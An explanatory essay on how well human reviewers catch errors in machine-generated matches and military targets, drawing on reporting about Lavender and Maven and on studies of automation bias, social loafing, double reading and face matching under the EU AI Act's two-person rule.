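The best-known accounts of how people review targets proposed by software come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual men were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that it marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate.

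One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

Checking the target's sex adds some independent evidence, but very little. Suppose the system links a phone to a militant who has given it away. If he gave it to his wife, an officer who hears a woman's voice on the phone will notice the mistake. If he gave it to his brother, the officer will approve the target, and so would a second officer who spent another 20 seconds listening for a man's voice.

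The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

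The two accounts conflict on what the software did, but their descriptions of the checking could both be true. The military described what its directives required, and the officers described what they said happened under pressure in the first weeks of the war. The officers' figures are hard to verify from outside, because the military has not published records of how long analysts spent on each target or how many they rejected.

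Targets can be approved quickly in the US as well as in Israel. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 on the US military's Maven system, which uses AI to find potential targets in images and other data. A US Army targeting officer said he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it. Some of the time saved may come from having the information in one place, so the figures alone don't show that he checked less carefully. An official at US Central Command said at the time that a human checked every step that involved AI.

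More recent US doctrine points to less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not release publicly. The doctrine describes a future shift from current practice, in which a human starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems.

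If an analyst has to approve an attack, it waits while the analyst is distracted, but if the analyst only monitors a system that acts by itself, the attack goes ahead unless the analyst notices a problem in time. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act does the opposite of the monitoring arrangement, since it allows no action on a match that nobody has looked at.

The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon did not say that a second person must confirm the first person's decision.

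Some targeting experts hope that more software could help catch mistakes, for instance by comparing proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. A public map is separate from the military's own data, so it may show that a building has become a school when a military database still lists it as a barracks. Two analysts who rely on that database may both approve the strike.

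Few detailed instructions for the people who review these proposals have been made public. An article on AI targeting on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical decision with only seconds to authorise an attack. It offers five draft procedures for military units because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

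## What a second checker adds when both see the same machine output

A second reviewer prevents a mistake by rejecting a false match that the first reviewer has confirmed. How often this happens depends on how accurate each reviewer is and how often both err on the same cases. Engineers who add a spare part to a machine often assume that the parts fail independently. Under that assumption, two parts that each fail one time in ten both fail only one time in a hundred. Two reviewers looking at the same alert on the same screen are unlikely to do as well.

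### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability p. If their errors are independent, both confirm it with probability p². If they tend to err on the same cases, the probability is higher:

P(both confirm) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always make the same errors.

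The formula follows from giving each reviewer a score of 1 for wrongly confirming a false match and 0 for rejecting it. Each score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The probability that both reviewers score 1 is the average of the product of their scores, which equals p² plus the covariance of the scores. Since r is the covariance divided by the variance, the covariance is r × p(1 − p).

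In an invented example, a camera system scans 100,000 passers-by and produces 100 false matches and nine true ones. Each reviewer confirms 30% of the false matches and 90% of the true ones. The same formula works for true matches, with 0.9 in place of p.

| Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 8.1 | 79% |
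| Two, with independent errors (r = 0) | 9 | 7.3 | 55% |
| Two, with correlated errors (r = 0.5) | 19.5 | 7.7 | 72% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the pair wrongly identifies 21 fewer people than a single reviewer would and loses less than one additional true match. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, both figures are halved. The second reviewer removes a share of the false matches equal to (1 − r) × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one reviewer accepts a false match, so the benefit falls in direct proportion to r.

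A second reviewer can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. Even in the table's best case, more than half of the confirmed matches are false, because the system produced so many more false matches than true ones.

The benefit also depends on p, the share of false matches each reviewer confirms. A second reviewer adds little when p is 2%, because the first leaves few mistakes to catch, or when p is 95%, because the second rarely catches the first's mistakes.

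Correlated errors alone can't make two reviewers worse than one at stopping false matches. Both must confirm a match, so the second reviewer can only reject matches that the first confirmed. Adding a second reviewer can let more false matches through, but only by making the first less careful or by changing how the organisation uses the system.

### Why two reviewers make the same mistakes

Two reviewers can make correlated errors without speaking to each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 false matches show people who look quite different, and each reviewer confirms 5% of them. The other 50 show lookalikes, and each reviewer confirms 55% of those. The average is still 30%. But even if the reviewers decide independently about each pair of pictures, they will both confirm about 15 of the 100, almost all of them lookalikes, compared with nine if every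 pair were equally hard. This is a correlation (r) of about 0.3.

Face recognition makes this problem worse because the software searches for faces that resemble those in the database, so its false matches include many lookalikes. A reviewer who could easily tell two random strangers apart may struggle with these.

A shared screen raises r further, because a misleading camera angle can fool both reviewers. A high similarity score displayed next to a false match makes both reviewers more likely to confirm it. It may also make them more likely to confirm other false matches, which raises p as well as r. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and always copies it, the pair makes the same mistakes the first reviewer would make alone.

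Two checkers are less likely to make the same mistake when they look at separate evidence. During the false missile warning of November 1979, a second officer looking at the same display would probably have seen the same apparent attack, but the radars and satellites showed none.

### Two-person crews and automation bias

In another experiment for NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. She gave the simulated flight task to 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Everyone had the automated aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted.

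In each pair, one student acted as pilot, tracking the target and pressing all the buttons. The other acted as co-pilot and helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring the system.

The second student made no measurable difference. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If the students in a pair had erred independently at that rate, and either could have stopped the pair, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 wrong instructions.

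Skitka also varied the training. Students who learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced these errors. No kind of training reduced missed events. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, appears to report the same experiment and reaches the same conclusions.

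This result is discouraging for the two-person check, but the pilot in the experiment could press a button without the co-pilot's agreement. A co-pilot absorbed in his sums could contribute nothing, and the crew would carry on. Under Article 14(5), a second reviewer who does nothing blocks the action, so he has to make some kind of decision about every match.

There is some evidence that professionals have the same problem. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study of pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no pilots working alone for comparison. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a 2001 study of aircrews by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which found that teams had no obvious advantage in either kind of error. The two may be the same study, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

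### Social loafing

Skitka's crews could have failed because both students tried hard and made the same mistakes, or because each relied on the other. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out that her experiment could not distinguish these explanations because it did not directly measure how much each student monitored the system.

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined them. Social loafing also affects attention. Skitka describes a 1989 study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

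People put less effort into shared work when nobody can tell who did which part, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. One explanation is that people try only as hard as they expect their effort to affect the result. By that reasoning, a reviewer who knows that a capable colleague will check the same match has less reason to look closely. The second reviewer also duplicates the first reviewer's work by definition.

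Working with others doesn't always reduce effort. People often do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether two reviewers each put in less effort than they would alone.

Several experiments in Germany have measured loafing directly. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey put 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. Participants simultaneously ordered chemicals, changed the coolant and monitored an automated process. To check the automation's diagnosis of a reaction chamber, they had to click on two readings. Half worked alone, while the others believed that the person sitting next to them was monitoring the same process and that only the team's result would count.

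Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked 85. When a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 for one person. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses, and chose independently which ones to check, would have covered about 137.

Pairs did better than individuals at the start, but most of that advantage disappeared as people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners checked less. The session lasted only 48 minutes, much less than a reviewer's shift. However, with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for pairs.

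The automation in that experiment never failed, so there were no mistakes to catch, but earlier studies had included failures. According to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues also found that people with a partner checked less, and so ran a higher risk of missing failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same, but people who expected individual feedback on their monitoring checked more than those who did not. Neither study compared the combined performance of pairs with that of people working alone, who did so well that a pair had little room to do better.

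In two experiments, Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, compared people who monitored automation alone with people who had a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. This suggests that partners can keep up their effort and that loafing is partly a matter of motivation.

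### When loafing cancels the benefit

A 25% loss in each person's detection rate can cancel the benefit of a partner, depending on how well people do alone. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures and having a partner cuts this by a quarter, to 45%, two such people working independently still find about 70% between them. But if someone alone finds 90%, the same cut leaves each partner at 67.5%, and together they find about 89%, slightly less than one person working alone.

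A second person is therefore more valuable in a task that people often get wrong even when they try, such as telling similar faces apart. Clicking on two readings is easy for anyone who bothers to do it, so one diligent person can do most of what a pair can.

A careful reviewer rejects 70 of the 100 false matches. If having a partner cuts this by the same quarter, each reviewer rejects 52.5 and confirms 47.5. If their errors are independent, both confirm about 23, which is more than the nine for two careful reviewers but fewer than the 30 for one. If their errors are instead correlated at r = 0.5, both confirm 35. Loafing and correlated errors together can make two reviewers worse than one careful reviewer, although neither does so alone in this example.

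The 25% figure comes from a different task, so it isn't a forecast for face matching. But the example shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a second reviewer catches some of the first one's mistakes, because the pair can still let through more false matches than a single reviewer who knew he was solely responsible.

### Checking after a robot

The first human reviewer of a biometric match is already a second checker, because the software has compared the faces first. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested how checking after a machine affects a person's attention.

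In one experiment, 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and they saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The pictures were blurred except in a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record which parts of each board a student had looked at and for how long.

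The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment. In the last quarter it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five, and students working after the robot found 3.30.

But the two groups had searched for about as long, uncovered about as much of each board, and said they had tried equally hard. The experimenters suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. Their attention seems to have slackened even though they kept moving the mouse.

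If face reviewers do the same, a log showing that someone spent 30 seconds on the pictures will not prove that he checked them properly.

The students who followed the robot missed about 34% of the defects that it had missed. If two of them worked independently, about 12% of those defects would get past both, compared with 15% for one student who had no robot. On these figures, adding a second person would do little more than offset the first person's reliance on the robot. The experiment was small, though, with only five defects for each student, so the true loss from that reliance could be much smaller or larger.

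### Pairs who did better

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. Cymek expected social loafing but mostly did not find it.

Participants looked for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, in grainy pictures that resembled mammograms. They had to ignore the letter F. One picture in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The second inspector could not see what the first had marked.

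People in teams searched for as long as people working alone and found at least as many targets. In each set of 80 pictures, which contained nine targets, a person working alone found an average of 3.58. Pairs found 6.38 between them, or 71%. Two people working independently at the solo success rate would have found about 65%, so the pairs did as well as independent errors would predict, or a little better. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3 in 320 pictures compared with 1.6 for one person.

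In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector did see marks, supposedly from a partner. A script made them, marking every target correctly until the last quarter and then marking none. The second inspectors spent less time on each picture than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9). But when the marks stopped, they found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, close to the 3.21 for people working alone. Pairs again found far more than individuals, averaging 6.06.

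An earlier study by Cymek and Manzey (2022) found more loafing. As Cymek describes it, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who worked second and could see a highly reliable partner's results checked much less, and they did not put the effort they saved into their other work. Those who could not see their partner's results did not loaf. In both cases, pairs still found more defects than one person.

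Several differences could explain why these pairs did better than Skitka's crews and the monitors in the control room. The letters were hard to find, so one person missed many that another could find. In the 2024 experiments, participants had only one task. The participants also took turns, while the control-room partners worked at the same time and could each hope that the other was watching.

The people in the 2024 experiments also searched the pictures without a machine, so no shared output influenced what they missed. Both reviewers of a biometric match start with software output indicating that two faces belong to the same person. The scripted partner in the experiments never wrongly marked a letter F as a target. Cymek therefore tested whether a second inspector finds what the first has overlooked, but not whether he rejects a wrong answer he has already seen. Rejecting a false match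 is closer to ignoring the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment, where having a second person did not help.

People may stay more alert after seeing a partner make mistakes. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. In another study, second inspectors of copper parts did not become less careful when they learned that their colleague was very experienced, perhaps because they could see that he had found only 66% of the flaws. If 99 alerts in 100 are correct, as may be true in London, the software resembles the highly reliable partner.

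### Scott Sagan on the dangers of redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, the political scientist whose work helps explain the missed checks at Minot, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. He gave three reasons, all of which have parallels in a two-person check.

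The extra guards may share a weakness with the existing ones or bring in a new one. When one cause defeats every safeguard at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure. In 1989, an explosion in the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner disabled all three of its hydraulic systems, although each could have backed up the others. Each new guard adds to the chance that one guard is working for the terrorists and can help them past the rest. For reviewers, the common cause is more likely to be a misleading picture.

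Sagan's next reason is shirking, or social loafing. He illustrated it with a simple model, which Bunn (2004) describes and criticises in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce everyone's effectiveness to 85% of what it was. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard does his job, assuming that the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

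| Guards | Effectiveness of each guard in Sagan's model | Effectiveness of the force in Sagan's model | Effectiveness of the force in Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's model, adding a sixth guard makes all the guards useless. Bunn found this implausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think guards stop working once there are six. In Bunn's version, extra guards soon stop helping but do very little harm. He added that nobody had published data showing how strong the effect is, and proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage to test their defences.

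The two models hardly differ for two people, the number Article 14(5) requires. Under Sagan's assumptions, a second guard still raises the chance of success from 75% to 84%, compared with 94% if neither guard shirked. Shirking would cancel that benefit only if it reduced each guard's effectiveness from 75% to 50%. Sagan's model is therefore a better argument against adding a fourth or fifth reviewer than against adding a second.

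Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, which means that people who feel better protected may take more risks, as a driver with good brakes may drive faster. A police force that trusted its two reviewers might lower the match threshold to catch more wanted people. If this raised the number of false matches in the example from 100 to 250, two equally careful reviewers with an r of 0.5 would confirm about 49 of them, compared with 30 for a single reviewer at the old threshold. More innocent people would therefore be stopped, even with the second reviewer.

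In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built Sagan's three reasons into a computer simulation of a security force. Common-mode errors could make the force less effective as it grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not have that effect. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they don't show that real guard forces behave this way. But they are consistent with the simple calculation for two reviewers, in which loafing did the most harm when the reviewers' errors were also correlated.

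Other critics thought Sagan had picked the wrong example. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. Bunn argued that more guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American power plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might stay and fight. A site with more guards can also apply a two-person rule, and Bunn noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule.

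A corrupt guard may be able to let attackers in alone, but a false match needs a second reviewer's confirmation even if the first reviewer is corrupt. A corrupt reviewer could still block a true match to protect a friend.

Bunn also raised practical problems that Sagan had left out. A site might put more guards on duty by making existing guards work longer hours, or by hiring new ones in a hurry and training them badly. An organisation that has to check every match twice could do the same. If it asks its present staff to review twice as many matches, they will be more tired and will do the first check less well.

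### Double reading of mammograms

Many breast screening programmes have long had two radiologists read the same X-rays for each woman. The task is difficult and cancer is rare, with about three to five cases in every 1,000 screenings. People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, so there are mistakes for a second reader to catch.

The evidence for double reading is mixed, despite its wide use. Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference. One concluded that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. None measured how hard each radiologist looked, so they can't show whether loafing explains the disappointing results. The second reader may also add little because both struggle with the same unclear X-rays.

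Double reading shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining two opinions. Suppose that five out of 1,000 women have cancer, and that two readers, who err independently, each spot 80% of cancers and wrongly suspect 4% of healthy women.

| Who must be suspicious before the clinic calls the woman back | Cancers found | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| The only reader | 4.0 | 40 |
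| Either of two readers | 4.8 | 78 |
| Both of two readers | 3.2 | 2 |

These figures are invented, and real clinics often settle disagreements through a third reader or a discussion. But a clinic that wants to find more cancers has to take one reader's suspicion seriously even if the other sees nothing. Article 14(5) works like the last row, since two people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

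Double reading in radiology is a poor guide to how many wanted people two reviewers would find. It is more useful as evidence of whether a second person notices what the first missed. A radiologist may miss a tumour, and a face reviewer may miss a sign that the two pictures show different people. If false matches are rare, radiologists and face reviewers both have to stay alert for something that almost never appears.

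In one hospital study of double reading that Cymek cites, radiologists who couldn't see each other's results (blind reading) found marginally more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms than those who could (open reading). In her own experiments, neither method was clearly better. Pairs detected 70% of the targets in the last quarter of the blind experiment and 67% in the last quarter of the open one.

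Nurses and doctors also double-check medicine doses, and the second person may know what the first decided. In interviews that Cymek cites, health workers described feeling less responsible, skipping the check when they were short of time, and deferring to a senior colleague. The second reviewer of a face match may likewise defer to a supervisor who has already confirmed it, even if the reviewer has the authority to disagree.

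## How people review face recognition matches

A reviewer of a face match has to judge whether two pictures show the same person. Psychologists have measured how accurate that judgement is and how much it changes when someone suggests an answer first.

### Comparing strangers' faces

Most people recognise friends easily, even in poor photographs, but they are much worse with strangers. When people in laboratory tests judge whether two photographs show the same person, their average accuracy often falls between 60% and 90%, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. Random guessing would usually give about 50%. The tests are also fairly easy, because both photographs are on the screen together, they are generally of high quality, and there is often no time limit.

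Matching faces for a living does not seem to make people much better at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a separate test, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training explained why.

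Training courses that last hours or days improve accuracy by about 6% or not at all. On this evidence, a deployer that needs competent reviewers under Article 14(5) would do better to test them than to send them on a short course.

### Choosing from a candidate list

A search of recorded images often gives the reviewer a list of similar faces, which is harder to judge than a single pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with real passport pictures. Passport offices search their databases for each applicant's face to catch people who apply under a second name.

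In the first experiment, 36 students each checked 300 lists. Each list showed an applicant's photograph above eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport pictures. In half the lists, the experimenters had swapped one of the eight for an older photograph of the applicant. The students had to find that photograph or say it was not there. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children.

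The second experiment compared three groups: 48 untrained people, 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work, and seven specialist examiners. Everyone had 18 seconds for each list. The untrained group was right on 47.6% of the lists, the officers on 48.1% and the examiners on 69.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have caught no frauds but would have been right on half the lists, slightly more than the officers managed.

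The examiners missed the applicant's older photograph as often as the other participants did, but they picked the wrong person much less often, which is the skill needed to check for false matches. However, the experiment included only seven examiners, and it cannot show whether training made them better or people with a talent for faces had ended up in the job.

These error rates do not transfer directly to police work. The adults' photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average, which makes comparison harder, and 18 seconds is not long for eight faces. But half the lists contained the right person, whereas by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, so White and colleagues suspected that real performance could be worse. They suggested testing this by inserting known matches into the lists that staff review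 at work.

### What a suggested answer does

A reviewer of an alert also knows that the software has found a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of this knowledge. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, excluding those who failed on pictures of celebrities. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person.

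One group saw only pairs of faces. A second group also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer. A third group saw the same labels but believed a human had made the decision. In the second and third groups, half of the volunteers saw each pair with the "same" label and the other half saw it with the "different" label, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

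The labels still had a moderate effect on the volunteers' judgments. Volunteers judged 19% of the pairs of different people to be the same person when there was no label, 25% when the pair was labelled "same person", and 17% when it was labelled "different people". If two reviewers err independently, raising each one's error rate from 19% to 25% raises the chance that both confirm a false match from 3.6% to 6.3%.

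There are two possible explanations. The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance people wanted to see before answering "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. A lower c means they need less resemblance to answer "same".

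| Label | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in d′ were within the margin of error, but c clearly differed between the two labels. The volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before, but lowered their standard for answering "same" when somebody had already given that answer. If this is right, making reviewers look at the pictures for longer may not remove the bias.

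The label influenced volunteers equally whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer, although more of them had said beforehand that they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than computers' (8%). A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has confirmed a match may therefore lower their standard too. A blind check, in which the second reviewer does not know the first one's answer, would remove the colleague's influence but not the software's, because both reviewers would still see the alert.

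Telling people to disregard the software does not seem to be enough to stop it from influencing them. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which an imaginary algorithm gave the right answer on 60% of the face pairs, the wrong one on 20%, and no answer on the rest. People did better when the algorithm's answer was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the experimenters had told them to ignore it.

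Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. As its title states, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found the same for people in a hurry. In live use, both conditions apply when an officer has a few seconds to judge a man whose scarf covers part of his face.

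However, the same article on time pressure describes experiments in which labels based on a real algorithm's scores made people more accurate than they were unaided. Software that is usually right can improve the average decision while making its own rare mistakes harder to catch.

### Averaging several people's judgements

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that a second person can help. Participants rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. They included professionals, students and super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces. The professionals had three months and could use their own tools.

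The researchers scored each participant by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. They then picked participants at random from within each group and averaged their ratings.

| Group | People | Median score alone | Median score of averaged ratings |
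|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.0 with four people |
| Professionals trained for quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 | 0.93 with two |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 0.98 with two |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.94 with seven |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. Suppose each rating reflects the real resemblance plus some personal error, for instance because one person pays too much attention to hair. When two people's errors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel out. In this simple model, averaging the ratings of two equally accurate people multiplies d′ by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This raises d′ by 41% if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but has no effect if they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

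With fully independent errors, the model predicts that pairing two of the professionals trained for quicker comparisons would raise accuracy from 0.87 to about 0.94, close to the actual 0.93. It predicts about 0.91 for two super-recognisers, well below the actual 0.98. With 13 people and 20 pairs of faces, some of that result is probably luck.

The choice of reviewers matters at least as much as their number. The median examiner working alone scored higher than ten students together. But every specialist group contained at least one person who did worse than the median student, so a job title does not guarantee a good reviewer.

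Different kinds of expert may also make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards answering "same person", while forensic examiners are slow and lean neither way. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which super-recognisers were stricter than other people about declaring a match, so the direction of the bias may depend on the test. If the newer result holds, pairing two super-recognisers would be risky in a check meant to stop false matches.

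Averaging two reviewers' ratings also differs from what Article 14(5) requires. If one reviewer is certain that two pictures show the same man (+3) and the other is inclined to think they don't (−1), the average is +1, a weak "same". Under Article 14(5), the second reviewer's doubt blocks the match. The near-perfect scores in the table therefore do not show how accurate a pair would be under that rule.

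### Adding an algorithm to the pair

Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms dating from 2015 to 2017, which are now outdated. The oldest scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the newest scored 0.96, above the median examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the newest algorithm's scores gave a median of 1.0, higher than averaging two examiners' ratings. The researchers inferred that an examiner's strengths differ more from an algorithm's than from another examiner's.

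Article 14(5) does not allow a police force to replace the second reviewer with software. Counting the software's score again would also add little, because in a real search the software has already picked the face for its high score, whereas in the experiment the examiner and the algorithm judged each pair without knowing the other's answer. A second algorithm from a different developer might add more, as an extra check beside the two people.

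### Discussing a match or judging it separately

Two reviewers could also discuss a match and give a joint answer. *Study looks at collaboration, facial recognition* (Fontenot, 2018) describes a 2018 experiment in which Géraldine Jeckeln and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas tested whether this works better than averaging two people's separate answers. Each participant judged half of a set of face pairs alone and the other half with a partner, discussing each pair before the two gave one answer. The researchers then averaged the answers that partners had given alone.

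Discussing answers in pairs and combining two people's separate answers were both more accurate than individual judgment, and neither method was better than the other. Discussion didn't reduce accuracy because the partner with more influence was usually the one who was better at the task. Combining separate answers from larger groups was more accurate still, and the average of eight people's answers was nearly perfect.

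The result makes sense if talking mostly leads a pair to adopt the better partner's answer. The weaker partner may have noticed something useful about the shape of an ear, but the pair loses that information if the stronger partner is confident. Averaging their answers keeps some of it. Alice O'Toole, the senior researcher, explained that combining answers helps only if people work slightly differently, for example if one looks at the eyes and mouth and another at the shape of the face. If everyone used the same information, the group would do no better than its best member. Howard and colleagues report a similar limit in an earlier study of pairs who worked together.

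In the Texas experiment, neither partner had given an answer when the discussion began. A second reviewer who opens a file and sees "confirmed" is in a situation more like that of the Maryland volunteers who saw a label. The Texas experiment therefore gives some reassurance about honest discussion, but not about showing the second reviewer the first one's decision. Separate ratings are at least as accurate as discussion, and they let reviewers work in different cities and at different times.

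Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared ways of combining people's answers on three face-matching tests and found that following the majority worked best. Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, so this finding supports adding a third. However, a third reviewer who settles disagreements also lets more false matches through, as calculated earlier.

### Current algorithms and the lookalikes they leave

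Face recognition has improved a great deal since these experiments. In a NIST test published in 2014, the software used in the passport study searched 1.6 million police photographs and found the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. By July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

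Newer results are better still, though the most recent claims come from a company describing its own algorithm. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest test of searches. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports that the company came first in every category of police photographs, including searches of 12 million identities, and cut its errors on border pictures by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. A police force would need to know the starting error rate and the threshold to judge what that cut means in practice. NIST's tests have also relied heavily on good portraits. The main dataset in an earlier round held 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" photographs, which are much easier to search with than a still from a car park camera.

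Better software reduces the number of false matches, but it can make each remaining one harder to spot. As algorithms improve, they stop matching people who look different to a human eye, which leaves lookalikes and relatives, such as Shaun Thompson and his brother. Larger databases have a similar effect because they contain more people who resemble the person sought. White and colleagues saw signs of this in their passport lists. When the applicant was absent from the list, people made more mistakes than in earlier studies in which humans chose the other faces from small collections.

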